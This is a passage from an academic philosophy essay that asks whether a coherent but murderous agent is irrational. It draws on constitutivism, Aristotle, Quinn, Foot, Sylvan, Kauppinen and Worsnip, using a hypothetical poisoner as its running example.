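5. For the same reason, she must want not to interfere with her later self's use of both capacities, and must want to help develop and maintain them.
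6. Other agents stand to her much as her later self stands to her present self.
7. So she must want to help, and not interfere with, the exercise of these capacities in everyone.

Smith moves from ideal agents to the rest of us by relying on his older view that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were ideal. He concludes that everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, and that these principles support basic education, healthcare, equality of opportunity and the freedom to live as one likes as long as others keep the same freedom. The ideal agent wants not to interfere *herself*, which differs from wanting as little interference as possible. For example, a poisoner couldn't justify killing her brother-in-law solely by the number of lives he would go on to ruin.

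### The poisoner's later self

Suppose the only poison she can get gives off fumes that will damage her memory in ten years, and she doesn't care. Hume would find nothing irrational in this. Smith would say that an ideal agent in her place would care, because the damage would leave her less able to find things out and get what she wants.

Michael Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, asks why a good agent has to preserve itself when a good missile destroys itself in hitting its target. If Smith stipulates that agents are different, he has picked the conception of agency that suits his conclusion. The poisoner might well think of herself as a missile and accept losing her memory to achieve her goal.

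Kathryn Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies on Smith's behalf that how long a capacity should last depends on when its work is done. Even a missile's heat sensor has to last until it has guided the missile to the target. Telling a joke ends with the punchline, but spending time with friends has no point at which it is complete. She argues that an agent's work is like spending time with friends. Eating a peach may end the desire for one, but people's deepest desires are for things they never finish doing, such as caring for their families and staying healthy. An agent's capacities must therefore last as long as the agent can make them last.

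This answers the objection for most people, who always have something else they want to do, but it works less well for someone whose only deep desire is for a single event, such as a man's death. Lindeman could say that agency is the capacity to realise whatever desires a person may come to have, and that the poisoner will want other things once he is dead. That seems likely, but she would then have a duty to desires she doesn't yet have, which is more than a Humean would allow. Lindeman also says in a note that an agent's capacities may cause their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. So even on this view, the poisoner could take a poison that killed them both.

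### Her brother-in-law

Smith extends the argument to other people by imagining an ideal agent who lives among others. Her capacities aren't secure if her neighbours might turn on her or fail to help when she needs it. They are more secure if her neighbours want to help her, and more secure still if her neighbours have the self-control to help even when they don't want to. Smith concludes that an ideal agent who wants to live among others must live among other ideal agents, each of whom wants to help everyone.

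The poisoner can accept much of this. It would be better for her if her brother-in-law wished her well, but it doesn't follow that she must wish him well. Smith answers that ideal agency has to be possible for people who live together, and that it is possible only if caring about each other is part of being an ideal agent. But the poisoner could just as easily conclude that no one who lives among others can ever be perfectly secure.

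Bukoski objects to the comparison with the later self because the woman who will have the damaged memory is the poisoner herself, while her brother-in-law is someone else. Bukoski says that to show this difference doesn't matter, Smith would have to assume the impartiality he is trying to prove. Lindeman replies that Smith needs only two similarities. First, the poisoner can directly exercise only her own present capacities, but what she does now affects both her later self's capacities and other people's. Second, her later self will depend on what other people do as well as on what she does now, so if she harms someone she will later need, she indirectly harms herself.

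The poisoner is very unlikely to need her brother-in-law. Lindeman answers that an ideal agent must have whatever she might need, however improbable the need. He might be the only person near enough to pull her out of a burning car. It also isn't enough for her to want help for herself and to treat other people well only when they seem likely to help. She can't know in advance who they will be, so someone who cares about everybody's capacities for their own sake is better prepared.

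But if remote possibilities count, so does the possibility that he will push her under a train, which she would prevent by poisoning him. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that helping someone may make him better able to hinder you later, and says that Smith must explain why this doesn't matter. Without such an explanation, the argument from dependence doesn't clearly show that the poisoner should spare anyone she has reason to fear.

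Like Gauthier, Lindeman recommends concern for others because it benefits the person who has it. Gauthier thinks it gets her more of whatever she wants, while Lindeman thinks it keeps her functioning well as an agent. If Smith is right, a person without this concern is a defective agent even if she never suffers for it. Unlike Kant's merchant, the ideal agent would want other people to flourish as agents for its own sake, and in that respect she would be virtuous.

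Bukoski also objects that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An excellent specimen of an agent may not be the fully rational person whose desires determine what we have reason to do. Lindeman answers that a person who lacked the desires that protect her thinking could get things right only by luck, and that a fully rational person doesn't depend on luck. This answer works for the desire not to deceive oneself, but it is harder to apply to desires about other people, because the poisoner can judge well what is worth wanting without caring whether her brother-in-law can.

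Lindeman doesn't reply to Bukoski's complaint that the resulting morality would depart too far from ordinary views, and she isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds. Smith has continued it in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), where he rejects his 1994 account of how reason can criticise final ends. That account relied on the claim that ideally rational people would come to want the same things. He thinks the nature of agency offers a more promising answer.

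### Why be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments shows that every agent is committed to morality. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. The poisoner could say she is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, a being who does nearly everything agents do but lacks whatever commits them to morality. If she needs a reason to prefer agency, constitutivists have to find it outside agency, and then agency isn't the source of all reasons.

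The usual reply is that she can only ask this question as an agent, because asking why she should be one means looking for a reason, and looking for reasons is what agents do. Someone who dislikes the rules of chess can stop playing, but she can't opt out of agency in the same way, because opting out would itself be a decision. In an example of Korsgaard's that supports this, you know that a device in your brain is determining all your thoughts today. You decide to work, realise that the device must have made you decide that, and go shopping in protest, only to realise that the device caused this too. Trying to outguess it can't help you choose, so you have to ignore it and decide as if you were free.

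Enoch denies that being unable to escape an activity gives its rules authority. If you could never leave a chess game, you might still wonder why you should care about winning. Hille Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks constitutivists don't need to worry about whether there is a reason to be an agent, as the objection assumes they do. That seems right if they are explaining what makes something a reason, because their explanation wouldn't be false just because someone had no reason to be an agent.

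In a later chapter, *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, Enoch says that Smith's version, if it is right, is better placed than earlier ones to answer such objections. But he still asks why we should care about the function of agency. Lindeman quotes his remark in a draft that anyone who feels the force of this question shouldn't be content to hear that it is simply what "reason" means. She answers that Smith only has to explain why everyone has certain reasons, not make everyone care about them.

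The poisoner does not want to stop being an agent in the ordinary sense of someone who weighs evidence, forms intentions and takes the means to her ends. If agency involves only this, she can't escape it, but the arguments of Korsgaard, Herman and Smith don't show that it commits her to sparing her intended victim. If agency also involves valuing everyone's humanity, it does commit agents to sparing him, but she may already be a shmagent who pursues her ends effectively without valuing his humanity. A Kantian therefore needs a single conception of agency that is both inescapable and enough to commit agents to morality.

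Some constitutivists would accept the richer conception and say that the poisoner is a bad agent, just as a blunt knife is a bad knife. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism of any kind is then Aristotelianism in new terminology. Aristotle also judged people by what makes a good member of their kind, but he thought that reasoning well requires a correct grasp of good ends.

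## The view that being rational includes grasping what is good

Aristotle would have called the poisoner clever but not wise. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness (*deinotēs*) as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. We praise it when the goal is noble and call it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronēsis*) includes cleverness, because someone who never achieved her goals would hardly be wise about action, but it also requires the right goals. Anyone who accepts this distinction can agree with Hurka about how well the poisoner plans and still say that her practical reason is defective.

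### Why wisdom requires being good

Aristotle accepts that a clever, wicked person who gets what he set out to get has in one sense deliberated correctly, though what he has got is "a great evil". But Aristotle thinks that to have deliberated well is a good thing, so he counts deliberation as excellent only if it reaches a good end, by the right steps and without taking too long. A doctor who misreads a chart and happens to prescribe the right drug hasn't deliberated excellently, because her steps were wrong. Aristotle also distinguishes deliberating well without qualification from deliberating well about a particular end. A poisoner who works out how to kill someone has deliberated well only in the second sense.

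He then argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the end, of the form "since what is best is such and such".
2. Only a good person finds the right premise evident, because wickedness deceives people about where to start.
3. So a wicked person starts from the wrong place, however carefully she reasons from there.
4. So a wicked person can't be practically wise.

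Virtue depends on wisdom too. Some children are naturally brave or fair, but Aristotle says that such qualities do harm unless reason guides them, much as a strong person who can't see will stumble badly. A truthful child might tell a violent man where his wife is hiding. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was wrong to think the virtues are forms of practical wisdom, but right that they require it.

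Plenty of people seem to know that what they are doing is bad, which casts doubt on the claim that wickedness deceives people. Aristotle could answer that a person can state a moral truth without seeing how it applies. He observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians but lack practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations and takes experience. A person may know that all heavy water is bad but not realise that the water in front of her is heavy. Similarly, the poisoner may agree that cruelty is wrong without seeing her own plan as cruel.

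But she may see that it is cruel and want to do it anyway. If she has no view about what is best and simply wants the man dead, she doesn't start from a false premise about the good. Aristotle assumes that people who deliberate take their ends to be good in some way. Humeans reject this, and so would Wallace, whose example was a woman who plans meetings with her lover even though she thinks the affair is a mistake.

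### Does virtue or reasoning supply the end?

Aristotle says that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom helps us find the right way to reach it. Taken literally, this sounds like Hume, since our ends come from character and we use reason to find the means. But Aristotle also refers to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension", which suggests that we grasp the end through reason as well.

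Jessica Moss defends the literal reading in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and in a later book. According to Hacker-Wright's *Phronēsis and Contemplation* (2022), Moss holds that our ideas of what is good come ultimately from what we have found pleasant. A child who grows up sharing things comes to enjoy it and to see it as good. She then uses practical wisdom to work out how to achieve the goals her upbringing has given her, but practical wisdom adds nothing to their content.

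Hacker-Wright objects that Moss's view doesn't fit the activity Aristotle ranks highest, the contemplation of fundamental truths. Someone can go through the motions of skiing before she enjoys it, and can do fair things before she is fair. But nobody can go through the motions of understanding, because reciting a text without understanding it gives none of the pleasure of reading it with understanding. Hacker-Wright concludes that people can't discover the value of contemplation through habit alone, so the intellect must supply that part of the end. Moss calls the case an "important complication". Hacker-Wright still agrees with her that the intellect doesn't motivate people independently of their character.

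Price (2012), in *Aristotle on virtue*, a reply to Hurka, gives reasoning a larger part in everyday decisions. On his reading, a person's character determines which goals occur to her as worth achieving in a situation, but she revises or gives up a goal if, when thinking about how to reach it, she finds that it is impossible, that the only way to it is morally unacceptable, or that it would require too great a sacrifice. Price's example is Socrates, who kept calm during a retreat so that he and his companion Laches would get away alive. If they could have escaped only by abandoning the wounded, for example, a wise man might have had to choose a different goal.

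This seems the most realistic account of how people deliberate. But to test her goals in this way, a person must already be a good judge of what is worth giving up for what. The poisoner has also tested her goal against the risk of arrest and decided that it was worth the risk. On all of these readings, a person with bad values can't correct them just by becoming cleverer.

### Quinn on the authority of practical reason

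Aristotle describes wisdom from the point of view of people who already value it, whereas Warren Quinn addresses his argument to people who think that practical reason is only cleverness. In *Rationality and the Human Good*, Quinn (1992) distinguishes the faculty of reason from rationality, which is that faculty's excellence. His opponents are neo-Humeans, who hold that the goal of practical reason is to satisfy a person's desires as fully as possible, once she has corrected them for misinformation and wishful thinking. Hume isn't one of them, because he denied that actions could strictly be reasonable or unreasonable.

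Philippa Foot, a friend of Quinn's, summarises his argument in a late lecture, *Rationality and Goodness*. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. We think of practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, whose standards every other virtue has to meet.
2. If neo-Humeans are right about it, practical rationality can permit or even require disgraceful actions.
3. An excellence that could require disgraceful actions would have no claim to be the master virtue.
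4. So either neo-Humeans are wrong about practical rationality, or it isn't the master virtue.

Quinn borrows Foot's example of Gustav Wagner, a deputy commander of a Nazi death camp who escaped to Brazil. When the authorities caught him at 68, he said he wouldn't be "the real loser", and reportedly added, "I thoroughly enjoyed Brazil, and I didn't think about the past". Wagner seems to have satisfied his desires well. If that made his choices excellent by the standards of practical reason, it is hard to see why a decent person should worry about falling short of those standards.

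Neo-Humeans can reply that practical rationality is not the master virtue but a useful quality, like a good memory, that bad people can also have. Hurka could say something similar, since on his account rationality is one good among several. But Quinn thinks that many neo-Humeans treat their theory as authoritative. He notes that the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey presents his account of rational choice as a theory of how desirable different choices are, and asks what could matter more than making the most desirable choice.

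The reply also changes what follows from calling the poisoner rational. People who ask whether it is rational to be just usually suspect that, if the answer is no, there is something foolish about justice. But if rationality is only a quality useful for any end, that answer means that justice sometimes fails to get people what they want, as people who act justly already know. Quinn's argument shows that a theorist who calls the poisoner rational because she satisfies her desires can't also assume that this is the most important thing to say about her choice, though it doesn't show that she is irrational.

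### Foot's later view

Foot argued in 1972 that a person with no moral concerns might have no reason to be just. In the lecture she calls that article "rather notorious" and says that Quinn's papers helped her to do better. Her example is a letter from a farm boy in the Sudetenland, dated 3 February 1944. He told his parents that the authorities had condemned him and a friend to death for refusing to join the SS, and that the two of them would rather die than stain their consciences with such horrors.

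Foot asks how this choice could be rational. Self-interest doesn't explain it. A theorist can point to the remorse the boy would have felt if he had joined, but Foot thinks it is special pleading to insist that remorse must always outweigh a whole life. She doesn't think his desires explain it either. We could say that he wanted to die rather than join, but if that makes his choice rational, then any choice is rational simply because someone makes it. Otherwise we would have to suppose that he had lost his desire to live and his fear of hanging.

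This seems unfair to the Humean. The boy could have wanted very much to live but wanted even more not to take part in murder. Humeans distinguish what a person most wants from what he happens to do, so they needn't call every choice rational. They have more trouble with a boy who knew what the SS did, didn't mind, and joined to save his life, because they can call him callous but can't say he acted against reason.

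Foot thinks philosophers have usually been wrong to start with a theory of rationality and then try to fit moral action into it. Following Quinn, she uses moral judgements to test the theory. If a theory allows that an action we know to be shameful, such as joining the SS, can be rational, then we should reject the theory. On her view, acting justly is part of practical rationality, whether or not it serves the agent's desires or happiness.

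Foot adds that moral considerations don't automatically override others. A promise is one reason to act, and a good reason to break it may outweigh it. Someone who has promised to return a book on Friday can reasonably keep the book until Monday if returning it on time would mean missing a job interview. Foot claims only that when an action really is shameful, all things considered, a correct theory of rationality must count it as contrary to reason.

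In 1972 Foot compared morality with etiquette, whose rules say what people should do without giving everyone a reason to do it. She now says that "should" in moral judgements obviously doesn't work like that. When the boy told himself that he shouldn't join, he meant that he had reason not to. This is a natural reading, but he may have been wrong about his reasons, and in 1972 Foot would have said that his words didn't settle whether he had one.

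The force of Foot's argument depends on whom it is for. Foot addresses someone who knows what is right and worries about why he should do it at great cost. If he worries because he accepts a theory on which only desire or self-interest gives people reasons, it helps to point out that he is surer that joining the SS was wrong than he is of the theory. But a Humean can be equally sure that it was wrong and still deny that every wrong act is contrary to reason. To conclude that wrong acts are contrary to reason, Foot relies on Quinn's premise that practical rationality has final authority over what we do.

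### Sylvan's doubts about means and ends

Formal and substantive theorists usually agree that rational people take the means to their ends, but disagree about whether reason requires anything more. This gives the formal account an advantage, because its central rule looks secure while the substantive theorist seems to add something doubtful. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, denies that coordinating means and ends is a basic part of rationality.

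Sylvan thinks instrumental reasoning has a specific form. For example, a person intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and so intends to pursue disarmament in order to promote peace. Much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning lacks this form. Someone who lays toy blocks to build a house is already building it, so laying each block is part of what she wants to do, not a means to it. Buying the blocks is a precondition for building the house. If I knock before entering your room because I respect your privacy, knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in on that occasion, not an attempt to produce a state of affairs in which privacy is respected.

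Sylvan thinks something has gone wrong when people do treat their own actions purely as means. A factory worker who sees no value in his work and does it only for the incentive is alienated from it, and has to manipulate himself into doing it. A true requirement of rationality shouldn't be one we comply with by becoming alienated.

Sylvan also argues from the value of being rational. A cup of coffee, good or bad, is no better because a reliable machine made it. Likewise, an intention is no better just because it stands in the right relation to some end. Sylvan assumes that being rational always makes an attitude better in some respect, and concludes that being rational can't consist in taking means to ends.

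Sylvan instead holds that rational people act *for the sake of* values. Someone who values equality and liberty may intend to treat others as democratic equals, and going to a meeting, listening and voting are then parts of treating them that way. On this view, Wallace's woman shows skill, and perhaps good theoretical reasoning, in planning her affair, but such "alienated cleverness" isn't practical rationality.

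Some of this depends on a narrow use of "means". If the poisoner intends to use a powder she doesn't have, and doesn't intend to get it, she fails in the same way whether we call getting it a means or a precondition. The argument from alienation is also doubtful, since a man who hates his job but needs the wages seems rational to go to work. Sylvan could say that he does it for his family, which gives the work some meaning, but then the ordinary description, that he works to support them, seems just as good.

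Even if Sylvan is right, the poisoner may not be irrational. Sylvan judges an act's rationality relative to the agent's own values, and allows that it can be rational even when there are conclusive objections to those values. Sylvan also suspects that moral requirements don't follow from the structure of acting for the sake of something. If the poisoner thinks of the murder as avenging her family's honour, her plan may be as meaningful to her as the meeting is to the democrat. So Sylvan's account is still formal in the sense used here. It helps the substantive theorist only by making the means-end rule look less secure as a starting point.

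### Kauppinen and the success of reason

A more direct way to connect reason with good ends is to ask what it would be for practical reason to succeed. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, does this within perfectionism. Like Hurka, he thinks that developing and using our reason is good. Hurka thinks this is because reason is essential to being human. Kauppinen doubts that biology leaves room for a human essence, and appeals instead to the capacities that make each person who she is. If a cult gives someone desires by bypassing her reason, those desires aren't really her own. He infers that her own nature lies in how she responds to the desires and appearances she finds in herself.

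Kauppinen then asks what this capacity aims at. In his example, a father is thinking about buying his son a dog. The father considers whether the boy would like it, whether it would help him become a good person, and whether the family has the time and space, rather than just picking one as he might pick a can of Coke. He is trying to get the answer right by weighing the reasons properly. Actions have ends, means and outcomes, and reasoning can go well or badly with each, so Kauppinen concludes that practical reason aims "to competently realize a harmonious set of self-chosen worthwhile ends".

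He calls this a formal aim, since it doesn't specify which ends are worthwhile. But whoever applies it has to judge the worth of a person's ends, a judgement that Hurka's measures of extent and organisation don't require.

| | Hurka | Kauppinen |
|---|---|---|
| Why reason matters | It is essential to humans | It is part of what makes a person who she is |
| What counts as practical success | Achieving many far-reaching, well-organised ends | Competently achieving worthwhile ends that fit together |
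| A difficult but clumsy and joyless climb of Everest | Valuable, partly because of the many steps it takes | Not in itself good for the climber |
| The hospital founder and the fraudster | Equally successful | The founder is more successful |

Kauppinen thinks we overrate worthless achievements for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Climbers care about reaching the top, so they are delighted if they succeed, and the delight is good for them. A skilful climb may also be beautiful. Kauppinen can't see what the climber would gain without the pleasure and the beauty. Someone who admires sheer determination may disagree, and to them the example will seem to support Hurka.

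The disagreement stems from what the father is trying to get right. A formal theorist can say that he wants a decision that fits his evidence, his love for his son and his other plans. Kauppinen thinks that he wants to respond correctly to reasons, including the worth of the ends themselves. A comparison with belief lends this some support. A detective who reasons perfectly from planted evidence and accuses an innocent man fails to find the truth she was after. If there are truths about which ends are worth pursuing, the poisoner may have missed them in the same way. But reflecting on what it is like to deliberate doesn't show that there are such truths.

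Kauppinen also ranks skilled wrongdoers higher than his principles seem to allow. He ranks nine ways in which a person can fall short of the aim of practical reason. A founder who plans well but loses her hospital to a fire comes second from the top. A fraudster who succeeds through skill comes fourth, assuming that his goal isn't worthwhile, and a founder whose own incompetence ruins her project comes sixth. But Kauppinen says that having the right goal matters more than pursuing it competently, and that success is good for a person only when the goal was worthwhile. Together, these claims seem to put the incompetent founder above the fraudster.

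Kauppinen also holds that pursuing a goal is bad for someone, and not just a missed opportunity, only if she had sufficient reason for neither the goal nor her choice of means. The fraudster chose his means well, so the fraud isn't bad for him in this sense. Kauppinen is ranking what is good for the agent, not moral character, and his category of "insufficiently valuable" goals includes pointless ones as well as cruel ones. We would need a further account of moral value to explain what is especially wrong with wanting to ruin 2,000 households.

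### The charge of circularity

If "rational" means "responsive to what is good", it is no surprise that rational people are good. Someone who defined health to include honesty could prove in the same way that healthy people don't lie. Such an argument falls into the circular half of Hurka's dilemma. The poisoner could accept this definition and reply that she never claimed to be rational in that sense.

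Aristotle's account looks especially vulnerable to the charge of circularity. He says that a virtuous character accords with the right rule, that practical wisdom determines the right rule, and that nobody has practical wisdom without virtue. Anyone who didn't already know which people were virtuous couldn't find out from this account.

The charge succeeds against anyone who claims to derive goodness from reason, but a theorist can explain how the two are connected without reducing one to the other. Similarly, a person can know only what is true, but we don't conclude that the theory of knowledge is circular, because nobody expects to derive the truths of chemistry from a definition of knowing. The theory can still usefully explain how people learn those truths through perception, testimony and argument. A substantive theorist can likewise treat it as a fact that the brother-in-law's life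 matters, and then explain what it takes for a person to recognise this and act on it.

This reply works only if the theorist makes a claim that could be false. Her claim that we recognise what matters through reason meets this condition. Hume thought that we do so through feeling, and Hurka thinks that loving the good is a virtue but not a kind of rationality. If she had merely chosen to call good people "rational", she would disagree with them only about language. So she needs to explain how people reason their way to better views of what is worth pursuing. Price makes a modest start by describing someone who revises her goal when she sees what she would have to sacrifice for it.

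Aristotle's claim that wisdom and virtue depend on each other is also less troubling if he is describing how they grow. A child with a good upbringing enjoys being fair before she can explain why. She learns from experience that giving everyone the same is sometimes unfair, and her sense of fairness becomes more discerning. People learn to play and to hear music in much the same way, improving at each by practising the other.

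Quinn and Foot use the judgement that joining the SS is shameful as evidence about what rationality is. This isn't circular either, but it would be if they then used the resulting theory to prove the judgement to someone who doubted it.

This defence leaves the substantive theorist without the kind of argument Gauthier and the Kantians were looking for, one that starts from premises the poisoner accepts and could move her. It also means that the theorist agrees with Hurka that getting better at means-end reasoning doesn't make the poisoner virtuous.

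### Is grasping the good enough?

A person can recognise much that is worth pursuing and still lack moral virtue. A pianist might organise her life around music, friendship and the study of harmony. She might practise intelligently and play beautifully, but leave her sister to look after their dying father and rarely think about him. Her ends would be worthwhile and fit together, and she would achieve them competently, so by Kauppinen's standard she would be exercising practical reason very well. His examples of worthwhile achievements include mastering the piano as well as curing the sick, and his standard doesn't require that any of a person's ends be moral.

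Aristotle knew of a related view, that the wise man minds his own affairs and politicians are busybodies. He replied that perhaps a person's own good can't exist without a household and a form of government. This gives a prudent person some reason to care about her city, but it probably wouldn't persuade the pianist to visit her father.

Aristotle gives a stronger answer when he claims that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. As Price explains it, every virtue involves being sensitive to whatever deserves attention in a situation, so a person who overlooks her father's needs isn't fully wise about anything that affects him. On this view, grasping the good means seeing everything that matters and how much it matters. The pianist fails to meet this standard, but so does nearly everyone else. We call people wise about money or friendship even when we know they are careless about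 something else, and Aristotle would have to say that we are speaking loosely.

Weakness of will raises a different difficulty. Suppose the poisoner comes to see that her brother-in-law's life matters and that she ought to let him live. At dinner he makes fun of her, she loses her temper, and she tips the powder into his glass. She has grasped what is good but failed to act on it, so if being rational required only grasping what is good, she would be rational despite murdering him. Substantive accounts usually avoid this result by requiring people to respond to what is good as well as recognise it. Many formal theorists would also call her irrational, because she intended to kill him while believing that she ought not to.

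She might instead control herself, put the powder away and go on hating him. She would then have done the right thing for a good reason, but she wouldn't yet be virtuous. Aristotle says that doing just acts unwillingly does not make people just. Price gives the example of a soldier who risks his life in a way that helps his comrades but sees doing so only as "a fatal chore". He acts as a brave man would, but lacks the attitude that would make his action fully courageous.

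On Price's reading, Aristotle's hero risks his life to save a friend for the sake of acting well. That can sound as if he cares more about his own record than about the friend. Price replies that acting well isn't a reward the man gets by saving his friend. To say that he acts for its sake means, in part, that he wouldn't save the friend if doing so were wrong. His concern for the friend is what makes the action good.

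The poisoner who has put away the powder lacks that concern. A substantive theorist could say that a fully rational person's feelings, like her choices, respond to value, and that it is a failure of reason to keep hating a man whose life she knows matters. Kauppinen already counts feelings among the ways people evaluate things. But if Moss is right about Aristotle, such feelings belong to a part of the soul that changes through habit, and the poisoner may need years of treating the man decently before she stops wishing him dead.

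## Whether the two sides mean the same thing by "rational"

Formal and substantive theorists agree that the poisoner's plans are consistent and that planning better would not make her kind. They may also agree that she has good reason not to kill anyone, and still disagree about whether she is irrational. Worsnip thinks much of this disagreement arises because "irrational" has two meanings, and that immorality is usually irrational in one sense but need not be in the other.

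### Incoherence and failure to respond to reasons

On this proposal, a person is structurally irrational when her attitudes clash, and substantively irrational when she fails to respond correctly to her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who gambles his life savings on a horse race. His beliefs and intentions may fit together perfectly, but he has strong reasons not to place the bet.

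A critic can recognise that someone's attitudes are incoherent without knowing which of them are good to have. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see, without knowing anything about his circumstances, that the two conflict. But to judge whether it is sensible for someone to apply to medical school, they would have to know what she has learned about the costs and her chances.

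Two attitudes can also go badly together without being incoherent. Worsnip imagines someone who plans to propose to his partner tonight and also plans for the two of them to watch a gory horror film. Either plan would be good on its own, but doing both may be a terrible idea. If he thinks the combination would be wonderful, though, his attitudes are coherent, and we need some views about romance to see what is wrong with his plans.

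This distinction doesn't quite match the one between formal and substantive accounts, because formal theorists can ask for more than coherence, such as well-supported beliefs or, in Hurka's case, far-reaching and well-organised ends.

Worsnip limits his claim about immorality to what he calls gross immorality, where the moral considerations against an act outweigh everything in its favour. He argues that such acts are substantively irrational unless the person is ignorant through no fault of her own, but they need not be structurally irrational.

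### Two poisoners

Two women each intend to kill a brother-in-law. The reluctant poisoner believes that, all things considered, she ought not to do it, while the untroubled poisoner sees nothing wrong with it.

The reluctant poisoner is acting against her own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. Most of them count this as irrational, because her intention clashes with her belief whether or not the belief is true. The untroubled poisoner has no such belief, so she need not be incoherent. If everyone has strong reasons not to kill, both women are substantively irrational.

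An amoralist may agree that the murder is morally wrong but deny that this is a decisive reason against it, much as a lapsed Catholic may agree that something is a sin and do it without misgivings. She isn't acting against her own judgement about what to do, all things considered. She would be incoherent if she also aimed to do whatever morality requires, but she has no such aim.

Some philosophers have trouble explaining how the reluctant poisoner is possible. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, expressivists hold that judgements about what we ought to do express attitudes such as desires and plans, and have traditionally treated those judgements as much the same thing as intentions. If so, her intention to kill would show that she didn't really think she ought not to. This is hard to believe, since people do stay up with a novel while thinking that they should be working.

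Becoming coherent would not necessarily improve her. She could do it by giving up the murder or by talking herself into believing that the man deserves it. Another woman might believe that family honour requires her to kill him but be unable to bring herself to do it, and in her case incoherence would be better because it would prevent a murder.

| Agent | Structurally irrational? | Substantively irrational, if everyone has strong reason not to kill? |
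|---|---|---|
| Believes she ought not to kill him, but intends to | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks killing him is morally wrong, but sees no good reason to stop | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Sees nothing wrong with killing him, and intends to | Not necessarily | Yes, unless misleading evidence has deceived her |
| Believes she ought to kill him, but doesn't intend to | Yes | In what she believes, but not in what she does |

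Humeans might say that the untroubled poisoner seems rational because she has no reason to spare the man. Worsnip questions this explanation with the case of Ben, who wants very much to avoid doing wrong. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Ben knows about the suffering but eats meat because he has decided, without good grounds, that the suffering carries little moral weight. Since he wants to avoid wrongdoing, even a Humean can say that he has a reason to stop. Yet there still seems to be a sense in which he isn't irrational, because he is following his own principles. If his coherence explains this impression, the poisoner's coherence may explain why she seems rational too. Her seeming rational would then be no evidence that she lacks a reason to spare the man, though this doesn't show that she has one.

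### Williams and the Kantians

Worsnip thinks Williams makes the same mistake as Foot. Williams held that a person's reasons depend on sound deliberation from what she already cares about. If sound deliberation only removes incoherence, his opponents can deny that having a reason depends on it. If it includes responding to reasons, they can say it includes recognising that the brother-in-law's life matters, and Williams would need another argument to rule that out. He might claim that people can't acquire a motive just by recognising a reason, but his opponents will deny that too, and Worsnip thinks the best Williams can hope for is a standoff.

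The distinction causes more trouble for Kantians who want to show that the untroubled poisoner is incoherent. Worsnip examines an attempt by the philosopher Julia Markovits, who argues that it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more fundamental end it serves. Her example starts with dental floss:

1. It is incoherent to value regular flossing but not dental health.
2. It is incoherent to value dental health but not a longer life or freedom from pain.
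3. It is incoherent to value these but not oneself.
4. It is incoherent to value oneself but not humanity.

Markovits thinks a similar chain leads from valuing any end to valuing humanity. Since every agent has some ends, she concludes that every agent who doesn't value humanity is incoherent.

Worsnip replies that someone could floss for its own sake. We find this strange because we doubt that it is a good reason to floss. But that is a judgement about reasons, and Ravi's critics could see that his beliefs conflict without making one. It would be incoherent to value flossing *as a means to* dental health without valuing dental health. But this stricter rule only requires a person to value what she is already aiming at. The poisoner values the powder as a means to her brother-in-law's death, and the death for its own sake, so the rule doesn't require her to value anything further.

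Markovits could use "incoherent" more broadly, but she wants to use coherence to settle disputes about reasons, so she needs a standard people can apply before they agree about reasons. The objection seems right, and Worsnip thinks it also applies to Korsgaard.

### Do people who don't care about morality have moral reasons?

Once both sides accept that the untroubled poisoner is coherent, they can still disagree about whether she has any reason to spare her victim.

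Worsnip thinks the burden of proof is on those who say the murderer has no reason not to kill. They usually accept that morality forbids the murder. If the facts about her victim can make it morally forbidden whatever she wants, it is odd that they can't also give her a reason not to do it. It doesn't help to say that reasons independent of desire would be mysterious, because moral requirements independent of desire would be just as mysterious. Foot's comparison with etiquette offers a partial reply, because it suggests that people don't always have a reason to follow a requirement.

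Worsnip also draws an analogy with belief. A man who thinks the earth is flat may be coherent if he also thinks the scientists who disagree are part of a conspiracy. Epistemologists still call him irrational, because he knows what the scientists say but doesn't recognise it as good evidence. Ben likewise knows that animals suffer but doesn't recognise their suffering as a decisive reason. Worsnip says that excusing people like Ben but not flat-earthers is "little more than anti-morality bias". Errol Lord suggests that rationality requires people to respond only to reasons they are at least somewhat disposed to act on. This would excuse amoralists, but Worsnip points out that it would excuse committed flat-earthers too.

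The analogy is persuasive if animal suffering gives everyone a reason, just as scientific testimony gives everyone evidence. Humeans accept that the testimony is evidence for a round earth whatever the flat-earther wants, but they deny that anything supports sparing the brother-in-law whatever the agent wants.

In *Rationality, reasons, and rules*, Hooker (2022) starts from self-interest instead. Parfit imagined a man who cares what happens to him on every day except Tuesday, and Hooker adds a woman who cares what happens to her everywhere except in Winnipeg. Both seem irrational. If rationality can require people to count future interests they don't now care about, Hooker thinks it isn't a big step to say that rationality can require them to give some weight to other people's interests.

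A Humean can reject the starting point, since Hume denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good. Someone who accepts it may still find the step to other people's goals a big one. Hooker himself says that the difference between one's own goals and other people's is not arbitrary in the way that the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday is. He also concludes only that rational agents must attach some importance to other people's worthwhile goals for their own sake, and the poisoner might do that by helping her sister.

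### Do we have reason to be coherent?

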